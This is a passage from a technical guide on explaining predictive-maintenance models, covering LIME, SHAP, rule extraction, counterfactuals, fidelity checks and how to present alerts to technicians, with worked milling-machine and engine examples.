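If fidelity is poor, one tree may be too simple for the whole table. Loibl, in a thesis at the University of Munich, notes that global surrogates often perform badly and studies the compromise of dividing the data into regions and fitting a simple model in each. For the milling machine, the natural regions are the three product grades, because the overstrain limit is constant within each grade. If fidelity is very good, the plant should test the small tree on real failures, since it may be able to replace the ensemble, as Rudin argues.

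Researchers do not always report fidelity. Alomari, Baptista and Andó (2024), in *Integrating Network Theory and SHAP Analysis for Enhanced RUL Prediction in Aeronautics*, trained a neural network to estimate the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines. They fitted a surrogate to it, computed SHAP interaction values and drew them as a network diagram, with thicker lines between sensors that interact more strongly. One strong link joins core speed and engine outlet temperature.

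The researchers read this link as evidence that adjusting the engine's speed can be crucial for managing its heat. But the SHAP values describe the surrogate, which imitates the neural network, which imitates the engine. Alomari and colleagues report the network's error, between 2 and 17 cycles depending on the engine, but don't report how closely the surrogate matches the network. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the link exists in the network, let alone in the engine.

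### A surrogate for a single alert

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance Applications* (Matzka, 2020) introduced the milling dataset together with an explainable model and an explanatory interface, and compared how well the two explained. A three-page follow-up, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance Applications using a Local Surrogate Model* (Torcianti and Matzka, 2021), used a local surrogate, which imitates the ensemble only near one row, where a very simple model may be good enough.

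The best-known way to build one is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which dates from 2016. It works as follows:

1. Take the row that caused the alert.
2. Generate several thousand artificial rows by drawing random values for each input.
3. Run the ensemble on every artificial row and record its score.
4. Give each artificial row a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
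5. Fit a linear model to the scores, so that errors on heavily weighted rows count most.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A coefficient of −0.05 on torque means that, near this row, one more newton-metre lowers the score by about 0.05. LIME's standard software computes the weight in step 4 as

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance from the original row, in standard deviations, and *σ* is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default width as ¾√*n* for *n* inputs.

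That default is wide for a method described as local. For a row with average readings, the squared distance to a randomly drawn row averages about *n*, while 2*σ*² is 1.125*n*. A typical row from anywhere in the table therefore gets a weight of about exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, however many inputs there are.

### How the kernel width changes the answer

Suppose a model has learned the milling table's power rule exactly. At a fixed speed of 1,500 rpm, the power is too low when the torque is below 22.3 Nm and too high when it is above 57.3 Nm. If an operation at this speed and 20 Nm triggers an alert, the correct explanation is that the torque is too low.

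LIME draws artificial torques from the spread of the training data, which centres on 40 Nm with a standard deviation of 10 Nm. With enough rows, the fitted coefficient depends only on the kernel width:

| Kernel width | Change in score per extra 10 Nm |
|---|---|
| 7.5 Nm (default for one input) | −0.48 |
| 18.4 Nm (default for six inputs) | −0.13 |
| Unlimited (all rows count equally) | +0.01 |

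With a narrow kernel, the linear model correctly shows that more torque would reduce the risk. As the kernel widens, it includes more operations whose torque is already too high, where more torque would increase the risk, and the two effects cancel. With an unlimited kernel width, torque appears not to matter, although it alone caused the alert.

A very narrow kernel makes the coefficients depend heavily on which artificial rows the program draws, because few of them land close to an unusual reading. Only about 54 of 5,000 random torques would fall within 1 Nm of 20 Nm, and with more inputs even fewer rows would be close. An ensemble's output is also constant between cuts, so in a small enough neighbourhood every row gets the same score and every coefficient is zero.

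### Why two runs can disagree

LIME draws new random rows each time, so two explanations of the same alert can differ. Burger measured this on a random forest trained on census records, using 1,500 rows to explain each of 250 predictions. To keep the artificial rows realistic, he drew them from the 150 real records nearest to the one being explained. Drawing a second sample from the same records changed the top-ranked input in 8% of cases.

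Burger then replaced the original sampling with LIME's own, which draws each numerical input independently from its overall spread. The top-ranked input differed from that of the original explanation in 90% of cases. LIME's version was also less faithful, with an average error of 0.089 at the explained record, compared with 0.043 for the original. Burger cautions that the two methods differ in several ways at once, so the test doesn't show which difference is responsible.

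In a third comparison, he shuffled columns within the realistic sample. This changed the top input in 16% to 20% of cases but hardly affected the surrogate's fidelity on nearby records. Two linear models can therefore imitate the forest about equally well and still rank the inputs differently, so a technician can't rely on a high fidelity score to decide which sensor to check first.

An average score can also hide errors near the point being explained. In a separate test with two inputs, Burger fitted logistic surrogates around 50 points close to a neural network's decision boundary. The squared error was 0.109 within a short distance of the explained point and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. The inner region contained 4.3% of the test rows, so it barely affected the average. Machines that have only just triggered an alert are also close to a decision boundary, so a maintenance team should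 measure the surrogate's error on the alert itself.

Random sampling can also produce rows with impossible values. When Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical census columns, 73% of the artificial records had such values, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help, because a normal distribution centred on zero puts half its values below zero. Drawing the milling table's two temperatures independently creates the same unrealistic pairs as shuffling them, so the linear model partly describes how the ensemble treats operations that never occur.

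LIME was more stable in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies it to energy systems. Explanations of detected faults were very consistent from run to run, while explanations of energy-use estimates varied more for buildings close to the boundary between two building types.

To improve LIME's fidelity, researchers have tried replacing its linear model with a more flexible one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* samples points from a ball around the one being explained and fits a nonlinear model to them. It reports significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset it tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a small tree-shaped neural network. Both methods lose the single coefficient per sensor that makes LIME easy to read.

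For a tree ensemble that the plant trained itself, TreeSHAP is usually the better choice because it works directly from the trees and gives the same result every time. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it is still useful when a supplier keeps the model secret. A team that uses LIME should run it at least ten times on each alert, at two or three kernel widths, and show technicians only the sensors that stay near the top of the ranking.

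### Rules taken from the trees

Unlike a coefficient, a rule includes the conditions under which it applies. In a single tree, every path from the first cut to a leaf is already a rule, such as the two tests that detect a heat failure on the milling machine. When a path cuts the same input twice, the program keeps the stricter cut, so "torque above 50 Nm and torque above 57 Nm" becomes "torque above 57 Nm".

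An ensemble produces one such rule per tree for every prediction, and the rules can contradict each other. Suppose 60 of a forest's 100 trees vote for failure and 40 for normal running. Each rule correctly describes its own tree, but if the program shows the technician only one of the 60 failure rules, the alert looks more certain than it is. The forest may also raise no alert for other operations that satisfy the same rule, because the remaining trees outvote that tree.

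The program can build a rule that always holds for the forest by combining all the conditions from 51 of the 60 trees that voted for failure. Any operation that meets every condition ends in the same 51 leaves, so it gets the same 51 votes and triggers an alert. The rule stays fairly short because each numerical input needs at most one lower and one upper limit. However, because each limit is the strictest among the 51 trees, the ranges can be so narrow that the rule covers little more than the operation it explains.

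Boosted models are harder to explain because their leaves hold small positive and negative amounts instead of votes. A single path through one of Su and Tseng's 200 trees might add 0.03 to the log-odds, which explains almost nothing about the prediction.

A program can instead look for a short rule that agrees with the ensemble most of the time. Beside the rule, it should print the share of operations matching the rule on which the ensemble issues an alert, and the share of all the ensemble's alerts that the rule covers. Without these figures, a technician cannot distinguish a rule that holds in 99% of cases from one that holds in 60%.

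*An Interactive Visual Tool to Enhance Understanding of Random Forest Predictions*, by Gurung, Lindgren and Boström, presents a tool that gives a simple decision rule for each of a forest's predictions and lets users change selected inputs to see how the prediction responds. Gulowaty's doctoral thesis at Wrocław University of Science and Technology replaces the whole forest with a readable model. His method selects some of the forest's rules, trains a decision tree on the area each one covers and combines the trees. On datasets of moderate complexity, the combined model performed about as well as the original forest. It avoids conflicting rules because it makes the predictions itself.

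### What would have cancelled the alert

A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output. The general method looks for a changed row *c* that minimises

$$\text{loss}(f(c), y) + \text{distance}(x, c)$$

where *x* is the original row, *f* is the model and *y* is the output the engineer would prefer, such as "no alert". The first term pushes the output towards *y*, and the second keeps the change small.

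Take a low-grade product on the milling machine, with a torque of 62 Nm and a tool that has 190 minutes of wear. The product of the two is 11,780 min·Nm, above the limit of 11,000 for this grade. The speed is 1,350 rpm and the process is 10 K warmer than the air, so the operation breaks none of the other rules. Suppose the ensemble has learned the overstrain limit exactly. Four changes would cancel the alert:

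| Change | Wear × torque | Limit | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce torque to 57.8 Nm | 10,982 | 11,000 | The operator, with a slower feed or a shallower cut |
| Fit a new tool | 0 | 11,000 | A technician |
| Reduce wear to 177 minutes | 10,974 | 11,000 | Nobody |
| Change the grade to medium | 11,780 | 12,000 | Nobody at the machine, since the order fixes the grade |

An algorithm with no information about milling would probably choose the impossible change, making the tool 13 minutes younger, because it counts as the smaller one. Most programs measure distance in standard deviations, so that minutes and newton-metres are comparable. Tool wear is spread fairly evenly from 0 to about 220 minutes, so its standard deviation is about 64 minutes. Making the tool 13 minutes younger is therefore a change of 0.2 standard deviations, while reducing the torque by 4.2 Nm is a change of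 0.42.

Engineers can prevent this by specifying which inputs the program may change. Some inputs also need more specific constraints. Wear can only increase, unless somebody fits a new tool and resets it to zero. Torque and speed are linked, so a machine that keeps its power constant would speed up to about 1,450 rpm when the torque falls to 57.8 Nm. This increase is harmless here but might not be on a machine with a speed limit.

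The smallest change is often not the most useful. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, each low-grade product adds two minutes of wear. After one more product, the tool has 192 minutes of wear, and at 57.8 Nm wear multiplied by torque is 11,098, so the alert returns. A new tool could run at 62 Nm for almost 90 products before reaching the limit. A planner needs to see both options and how long each would last.

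A real ensemble would place the limit slightly differently, perhaps at 57.2 or 58.5 Nm, and noise in the torque sensor could push the reading back across it, so a recommendation should leave a margin. Some alerts are also false, and their counterfactuals show the operator how to avoid a failure that was not going to happen.

A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so a program searching for a counterfactual has no gradient to follow. It can instead test values just past each split. Su and Tseng's model has at most 12,600 splits, so checking every change to one input is quick. Changing two inputs together could mean testing tens of millions of combinations, so programs often use a heuristic search that may miss the smallest change.

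### Counterfactuals for remaining useful life

Andringa, Baptista and Santos (2025) applied counterfactuals to the simulated C-MAPSS engines in *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework*. Their model is a neural network that reads 14 sensors over 30 cycles, or 420 numbers, and outputs a range of possible remaining lives. They used a program called DiCE to find changes to these inputs that would raise or lower the estimate by ten cycles. DiCE looks for several counterfactuals at once and favours ones that differ from each other.

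The counterfactuals, plotted over an engine's life, show in which direction each sensor reading would have to change. The researchers suggest using them to judge repairs. For example, if washing the engine with water lowers a temperature by a known amount, the counterfactual for that amount would give the expected gain in life.

This reasoning holds only if the temperature causes the wear. Andringa and colleagues give a counterexample: when poor lubrication makes a machine run hot, the temperature is a symptom, and the lubrication needs fixing. Cooling the sensor would raise the network's estimate and do nothing for the engine. Yet they write in their abstract that counterfactuals can reveal that a one-degree adjustment extended an engine's life by 30 cycles. A counterfactual can reveal only that the estimate would change by 30 cycles. They did not test the advice on engines, even simulated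 ones, or show it to technicians.

They also used counterfactuals as extra training data. Adding ones that made the network more certain reduced its error from 9.56 to 8.47 cycles, while adding ones that raised and lowered the estimate increased it to 10.26. The benefit is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives an error of 10.95 for what appears to be the same network without extra data, which differs from 9.56 by more than the improvement.

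### Counterfactuals on real trucks

Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (*SurvCF(t)*, 2026) tested a newer method on two sets of simulated engines and on the Scania truck data. Engineers first mark which inputs the program may change. The program looks for small, smooth changes to the last 20 readings that raise the predicted life by a chosen percentage without straying from the training data. It then restores the changed inputs to their original values one at a time, keeping each restoration if the prediction still reaches the target.

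For a target of 5% more life, the results were:

| Data | Target reached | Judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| C-MAPSS engines | 73% | 27% |
| N-CMAPSS engines (real flight conditions) | 92% | 77% |
| Scania trucks | 38% | 95% |

The percentages and their standard deviations are consistent with samples of 15 engines, 13 engines and 66 trucks, so the engine results are very rough. Karazian and colleagues conclude that plausibility stayed above 0.77 throughout, but their C-MAPSS result contradicts this. Larger targets were harder to reach, and when the target was 50% more life, the method reached it for none of the N-CMAPSS engines and 15% of the trucks.

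The truck explanations would also be hard to use. On average, the method had to change about 84% of the counters it was allowed to edit, even for the 5% target. In one good case the researchers show, a truck's predicted life rose from 77 to 97 time steps after changes to three of its eight counters. But the counters are labelled only with codes such as 171_0, so a fleet manager could not tell what the driver should do differently.

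Any counterfactual on past readings is also hard to act on, because the driving has already happened. A planner can follow the advice only by assuming that similar changes to the next 20 readings would have the same effect as the method's edits to the past 20, and the study does not test this.

### Changing a pattern instead of a reading

Vibration and current signals may contain thousands of readings per second, and a counterfactual that changes 40 of them is of little use to a technician. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) splits a signal into components that a person can name, such as its overall scale and its frequency bands, and searches for changes to those. In its example, which classifies human movement, the output would change from "walk" to "sit" if the scale of the movement changed. On a pump, the same method could report that the alert would stop if the vibration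 in one frequency band fell by half. A reliability engineer could compare that band with the known vibration frequencies of a damaged bearing.

Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) found in *GenFacts* that existing methods for signals from several sensors often produce counterfactuals that are implausible or fail to change the output. Their program starts from typical examples of the desired class and keeps the counterfactual realistic while it searches. On radar recordings of hand gestures and on handwritten letters, it improved plausibility by 18.7% over the best earlier methods. They conclude that realism matters more than changing as few readings as possible.

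That conclusion probably applies to machines too. When a bearing wears, vibration, temperature and motor current tend to rise together, so a counterfactual that changes only one of them is unlikely to describe a real machine.

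## Checking whether an explanation is right

An explanation of an alert can be wrong because it misdescribes the model, or because it accurately describes a model that has learned something false about the machine. Engineers need to know which, because a better explanation method won't correct the model.

### Model reasons and root causes

SHAP values can at best describe the model. If poor lubrication makes a bearing run hot and the model relies on the temperature sensor, SHAP will correctly attribute the prediction to temperature. It will attribute nothing to lubrication, the root cause, if the data has no column for it.

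Maintenance researchers sometimes blur this difference. Cummins and colleagues describe a project on unplanned shutdowns that presented SHAP as an effective tool for root cause analysis. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that such attributions describe associations. They become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, and the assumptions hold even less often.

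Some failures in the milling data are random by design, which makes them an extreme case. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) counts 19 of them, although the dataset's documentation mentions only 5. If an ensemble raised an alert on one of these rows, SHAP would still attribute the alert to the sensors, even though none of them were related to the failure.

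### Replacing the readings an explanation names

Checking that SHAP credits add up to the model's output does not test whether an explanation is right, because the method is built to make them match. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that the sums matched almost exactly in all 3,240 explanations, but they would still match if a program swapped the credits of two sensors by mistake.

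A better test is to change the readings that the explanation names and see whether the output moves. For a single alert, an engineer can:

1. Pick the two or three sensors with the most credit.
2. Replace their readings with ones from healthy periods of the same machine, under a similar load.
3. Repeat this with many healthy periods and record the average drop in the score.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen sensors.

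If the named sensors don't lower the score clearly more than the random ones, the explanation probably doesn't describe the model.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, ran a similar test on neural networks that estimate the remaining life of the simulated C-MAPSS engines from 30 cycles of readings. They compared three ways of explaining an estimate. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each reading on the way from an average input to the real one. Occlusion blanks out a small patch of readings at a time and records the change. Attention weights show how much the network draws on each cycle. For 40 test engines, the researchers replaced the top-ranked 20% of readings with average values. They also did the reverse, starting from an average input and restoring only those 20%:

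| Method | Change in estimate after removing the top 20% (cycles) | Gap left after restoring only the top 20% (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 | 11.7 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 | 10.7 |
| Attention weights | 12.6 | 39.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues are right to advise against using attention weights to identify a sensor, because these weights rank only cycles. The size of the gap in the test results is less certain. The attention weights came from a different network than the other two explanations, and the results include no comparison with randomly chosen readings. The test also favours occlusion, because both blank out readings.

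For tree ensembles, removing inputs in the order an explanation ranks them sometimes doesn't show which explanation is better. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the fidelity score for an XGBoost model was about 0.62 regardless of how many inputs the researchers removed and whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them, possibly because removing the first few inputs had already changed the predictions as much as they could change.

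Explanations may also be less faithful when the model is wrong, which is when a workshop most needs them. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found this tendency, especially with LIME. Wrong predictions can make up most of a workshop's alerts, as in the truck study by Dimidov and colleagues, where about 96% were false.

Replacing readings, like shuffling them, can create combinations that never occur on the machine. One way to avoid this is to remove the sensor from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) describes a version for process curves of 500 points each. The researchers used Shapley values to find the most important of four phases in the curve, then altered one phase at a time and retrained the model on the altered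 data.

Retraining answers a slightly different question, though, because a model retrained without one of two duplicate gauges will simply rely on the other.

### Retraining and comparing the explanations

Another check is to keep all the sensors but change the training data. An engineer draws a new sample of machines, retrains the ensemble, explains the same alerts again and counts how often the top sensor stays the same. The engineer should sample by machine, not by row, and again count correlated sensors as one group.

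Nguyen and colleagues show that adding noise to the readings can miss instability that retraining reveals. The rankings before and after adding noise of 5% of a standard deviation had a correlation of about 0.98 for all three methods. When they retrained the same network from a different random start, the correlation was only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. They recommend that engineers file such a model with its error on the standard test engines, the results of the removal test and the agreement between retrained models.

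The best-known study of this kind in maintenance is *Performance of Explainable AI Methods in Asset Failure Prediction*, by Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2022). They trained XGBoost, a random forest, a support vector machine, a neural network and an EBM on FD003, a C-MAPSS subset of 100 engines with one operating condition and two kinds of fault. The models' errors were nearly equal, from 14.8 cycles for XGBoost to 15.4 for the EBM. The researchers then used SHAP and LIME to explain the four black-box models' predictions for ten randomly chosen engines.

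They measured two properties. Stability asks whether similar readings get similar explanations:

$$L_i = \max_j \frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert}$$

Here *x* is a set of readings, *φ* is its list of credits and *j* runs over the neighbours of *i*. A lower value is better. Consistency asks whether two models, or two methods, explain the same readings alike:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert \phi_1 - \phi_2 \rVert}$$

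If one model's credits for two sensors are −0.6 and −0.2 and another's are −0.3 and −0.6, the Euclidean distance between the two explanations is 0.5 and their consistency is 0.67. Identical explanations have a consistency of 1.

SHAP was steadier than LIME and the EBM. The credit LIME gave to features fluctuated in the middle of an engine's decline, when a planner would most want an explanation. Consistency was far from 1 overall. It was highest when the same method explained similar models, such as SHAP with XGBoost and the random forest, and lower when SHAP and LIME explained the same model, so some of the disagreement comes from the methods.

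Jakubowski and colleagues point out that a stability value is meaningful only when compared with another, and that consistency depends on the scale of the credits. In the example above, credits ten times as large would give a consistency of 0.17. The EBM's credits are the model itself, so they fluctuate because its predictions do, and its poorer stability isn't an error of explanation. If a model has learned a sharp limit, such as the milling machine's power rule, its explanation should change abruptly at that limit.

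Kononov, Klyuev and Tashkinov (2023), in *Prediction of Technical State of Mechanical Systems*, cite this study as one reason to trust SHAP values. The study is weak support because an explanation can be consistent but still wrong.

Results on one dataset are also a poor guide to results on another, so a plant has to run the checks on its own models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations across many models that fit the same data about equally well. SHAP failed the paper's faithfulness test in 6% of cases on house-price data and 26% on wine-quality data.

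### When two methods disagree

If SHAP and LIME name different sensors for one alert, at least one of them may be misleading. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but cared little about the size of the credits because different methods use different scales.

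The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose SHAP's top three inputs for a milling alert are torque, tool wear and speed, and LIME's are tool wear, torque and air temperature. Their feature agreement is two thirds because they share two of three inputs, and their rank agreement is zero because no input has the same place in both lists. A technician could ignore the zero rank agreement, since both lists suggest an overstrained tool.

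Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on arrest records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave opposed rankings on some predictions. The methods disagreed about as much on random forests as on boosted trees. In an online study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

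*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because each method rests on different assumptions. The milling table's overstrain rule shows how explanations can differ even when the model makes no error. An operation on a low-grade product with 190 minutes of wear and a torque of 60 Nm breaks the low-grade limit but not the medium-grade one. If it is compared with a healthy operation on another low-grade product, at 100 minutes and 40 Nm, wear and torque each get half the credit. If the healthy product is medium-grade, wear, torque and grade each get a third. Both explanations are right, but only the first is useful at a machine where the order fixes the grade. Engineers should therefore record which reference rows they used, which is an item on the survey's reporting checklist.

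Explanation methods sometimes disagree because they answer different questions, but that doesn't account for every disagreement. LIME's answer can change with its kernel width or random sample even when the question stays the same. Agreement doesn't prove an explanation right either, because LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP both query the model with artificial rows and can be wrong in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, while treating explanations as one debugging signal among several. Such training may make explanations easier to present, but it means agreement can no longer serve as a check.

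Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone who controls a model can manipulate the explanations both methods produce. A plant has no reason to do this with its own model, but it should be cautious with explanations of a supplier's secret model. It can at least run the removal test using real readings from its own machines.

### When exact Shapley values mislead

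A more basic objection is that even exact Shapley values can misrepresent which inputs matter. Huang and Marques-Silva showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that an input can matter to a prediction and still get a value of zero. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

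Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs, which translates easily to a pump. A model predicts the pump's remaining life from the state of its seal and its vibration, and all four combinations are equally common:

| Seal | Vibration | Predicted life |
|---|---|---|
| New | Low | 100 days |
| New | High | 100 days |
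| Old | Low | 120 days |
| Old | High | 40 days |

The model's average prediction is 90 days. For a pump with a new seal and low vibration, it predicts 100, and SHAP divides the 10-day difference between the two features. If SHAP adds the seal first, the expected life rises from 90 to 100, and the vibration then adds nothing. If it adds the vibration first, the expected life rises to 110, and the seal then lowers it to 100. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives the seal 0 days and the vibration 10, even though the model predicts 100 days for any pump with a new seal, whatever its vibration.

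Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score that applies the same Shapley rule but gives a group of inputs a value of 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Here the seal gets all the credit. On three datasets with XGBoost models, they compared the top five inputs under the two scores. The average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, where identical rankings would score 0.97.

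An earlier paper from this line of work, *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025), calls SHAP's rankings misleading in almost all its tests. It counts a ranking as misleading when it differs from the corrected score, so the tests can't show which definition is more useful to an engineer. The strict version of the corrected score also has a drawback for machines, because it covers every combination of the other readings, including ones that never occur.

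*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that the important choice is how to value a group of known inputs, and that no rule for dividing the credit can make up for a poor choice. SHAP uses the expected output, so it measures how far each reading moves the forecast on average. It doesn't show which reading keeps the forecast at its current value, but the removal test does. Changing the pump's vibration reading leaves the estimate at 100 days, while changing the seal reading moves it to 120.

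### Testing on failures with known causes

For most machines, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, but the milling dataset has written failure rules that provide it. For example, the explanation of a heat failure should include the two temperatures and the speed.

An engineer can use the rules to tell whether an error comes from the explanation method or the model. The engineer first writes the rules as a short program and applies the method to its alerts, as if it were a trained model. If the explanation identifies the wrong sensors, the error is in the method, because the program's logic is known. The engineer then applies the method to the trained ensemble's alerts on the same rows. If the method identified the right sensors for the program but identifies the wrong ones for the ensemble, the ensemble has probably learned something other than the rule.

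Passing this test on simulated data doesn't guarantee good explanations at a plant. A plant's nearest equivalent to simulated data is a file of past failures in which technicians opened the machine and confirmed which part had broken. Even a few dozen such failures would help, provided the engineers keep them out of the training data.

### Comparing with engineering knowledge

Reliability engineers judged sensors long before SHAP existed, using scores that need no model. A researcher at Istanbul Medeniyet University compared three of these scores with SHAP rankings:

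- Monotonicity measures how consistently a reading rises or falls over an engine's life.
- Trendability is the strength of its correlation with time.
- Prognosability is high when the reading ends at about the same value in every engine that fails. If the final values have a standard deviation of 5 and the average change over a life is 20, the score is exp(−5/20), or 0.78.

The researcher trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model on 208 of the 260 engines in FD002, a C-MAPSS subset with six operating conditions, and tested them on the other 52. TreeSHAP was then used to explain both models. The sensors' average on the three older scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their SHAP ranking for gradient boosting and 0.64 for the random forest. Four sensors that did well on the older scores were also among SHAP's top five.

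The exceptions are harder to interpret. SHAP ranked the bypass ratio first, although its final value varied widely between engines, and the corrected fan speed second, although it scored moderately at best on the older measures. The researcher concludes that SHAP resolves what those measures leave unclear, but SHAP shows only what the model uses. A model that relies on a sensor whose final value varies widely may be exploiting a useful trend, or it may be fragile.

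A rank correlation also ignores the direction of an effect. In this study's summary chart, high pressure at the compressor outlet lengthens the predicted life, but another of its charts links high pressure, combined with a low bypass ratio, to a short life. Kononov and colleagues, working on the simplest subset, found that high pressure with a low ratio of fuel flow to pressure often went with a higher risk of failure. The six operating conditions may explain the difference, since they also change the pressure. An engineer should settle the question before anyone acts on the chart.

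Kononov and colleagues checked their pattern against what happened to the engines. Of the 20 engines that showed it most strongly, 18 failed within the 30-cycle horizon. The pattern is therefore real, though slightly less reliable than the model's own alerts, which were right in 22 of 23 cases at the balanced threshold.

Surprising explanations can also be worth following up. *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) grouped simulated engine failures by their SHAP values and described each group with a short rule. Fan speed identified the fan failures, as an engineer would expect, but the researchers were surprised that pressure at the burner outlet identified failures of the high-pressure turbine. They suggest that experts investigate such findings as possible root causes. An engine inspection would be needed to confirm them.

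### Using explanations to debug the model

Engineers can benefit from these checks even if no technician sees an explanation, most clearly by finding leakage. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) combined real sensor readings with a simulated water network and labelled the rows partly by rules applied to the inputs. A random forest reached an F1 of 0.9998 with a random split, but the score meant little because the model could reconstruct the labels from the inputs.

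A SHAP ranking of such a model should put the columns that define the labels at the top, which would warn an engineer who knows how the labels were defined. Neji and colleagues removed the leak by splitting the data by time, holding out some types of attack and dropping the task of reconstructing the labels. After these changes, no model classified attacks better than a program that always predicted "normal".

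An explanation helps only if somebody questions it. The milling study by Zhao and colleagues used the dataset's heat-failure flag as an input. The flag had a strong positive SHAP value, which the researchers took as confirmation that heat management is critical. But the flag records a failure that has already happened, so it would not be available when a planner needs the alert.

The same problem can occur in less obvious columns of maintenance logs. For example, a field for reserved spare parts may predict failures very well because technicians reserve a part after they notice the fault. An engineer should check who fills in each column near the top of a SHAP ranking, and when.

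Explanations can also reveal faulty sensors. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a system trained on recorded data from several facilities. The system relies on sensors staying calibrated and connected to the right machines, and has no separate model to detect sensor faults. A team could check for such faults by comparing the average credit each sensor receives for the predictions across sites and months. If one sensor's credit jumps at one site, someone should check the wiring before concluding that the machine is failing.

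In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), researchers falsified some signals from a nuclear reactor to imitate an emergency shutdown and used SHAP to help locate the false ones. They also wrote rules for signals that normally move together, but the rules required knowing the exceptions, and some relationships varied too much to use.

Good test scores can't replace this kind of inspection. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found that models trained to spot departures from normal often reach correct results from the wrong features, which standard validation misses. The cause was often the models' structure rather than the data, so collecting more data would not have helped. The warning applies to systems like the one on the Porto trains, which learns only from normal operation.

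Wind farm operators use a power curve model to predict how much electricity a turbine should produce in a given wind, and a persistent shortfall suggests a fault. *XAI for transparent wind turbine power curve models* (2022) used operating data from real turbines and compared each model's credits with those of a standard physical model. Some models had learned something close to the textbook physics, and others had learned little of it. The large neural network performed best but departed furthest from the physics, while a random forest and a smaller network stayed closer to it.

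*An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve* (2023) found that models with physically plausible reasoning were more robust in conditions outside their training data. The physical model is an imperfect standard, because data-driven models are more accurate partly because they learn the quirks of individual turbines. But an operator choosing between two models with similar errors can reasonably take the one whose reasoning an engineer recognises, since future winds may differ from the training data.

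## Presenting the explanation to technicians and planners

An explanation that passes every check can still be useless in the workshop. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) surveys systems that monitor factory workers for fatigue. It describes the output of methods such as SHAP and LIME as "technically valid but operationally inert". In its example, a message that variable X1 drives fatigue should become an instruction to lower the worker's bench. The printed instruction is "lower the bench 85 cm", which would put most benches near the floor, so the intended meaning is probably to a height of 85 cm. Plain instructions can also be wrong, so someone who knows the equipment should read them before technicians do.

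### What an alert should contain

A usable alert has six parts, and the model supplies little of the content:

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Suspected component | An engineer's list of which sensors belong to which part |
| Evidence in physical units | Current readings beside their normal range |
| Urgency | The prediction horizon, and what happens if the machine fails in service |
| Confidence | How often earlier alerts of this kind led to a repair |
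| What to inspect first | The maintenance manual and past work orders |
| A way to reject the alert | A short form with a few reasons to choose from |

SHAP or a rule can select which readings to show, but the display should give the readings themselves, with their normal ranges. A technician can use a hand-held thermometer to check a bearing temperature shown as "84 °C, normally 60 to 70 °C at this load", but can do nothing with a contribution of +1.2 log-odds from that temperature.

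A record such as "9 of the last 12 alerts of this kind led to a repair" is a safer way to show confidence in an alert than the model's score, because artificially balanced training data can inflate the score. If there have been only two such alerts, the message should include that number.

Pereira and colleagues argue that telling workers about uncertainty is pointless unless they have the authority to act on it, so a technician must be able to reject an alert. Retraining a complex model on that feedback can take hours or days, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN (2022 to 2025). A rejection should therefore have some immediate effect, such as silencing the alert on that machine until its readings change.

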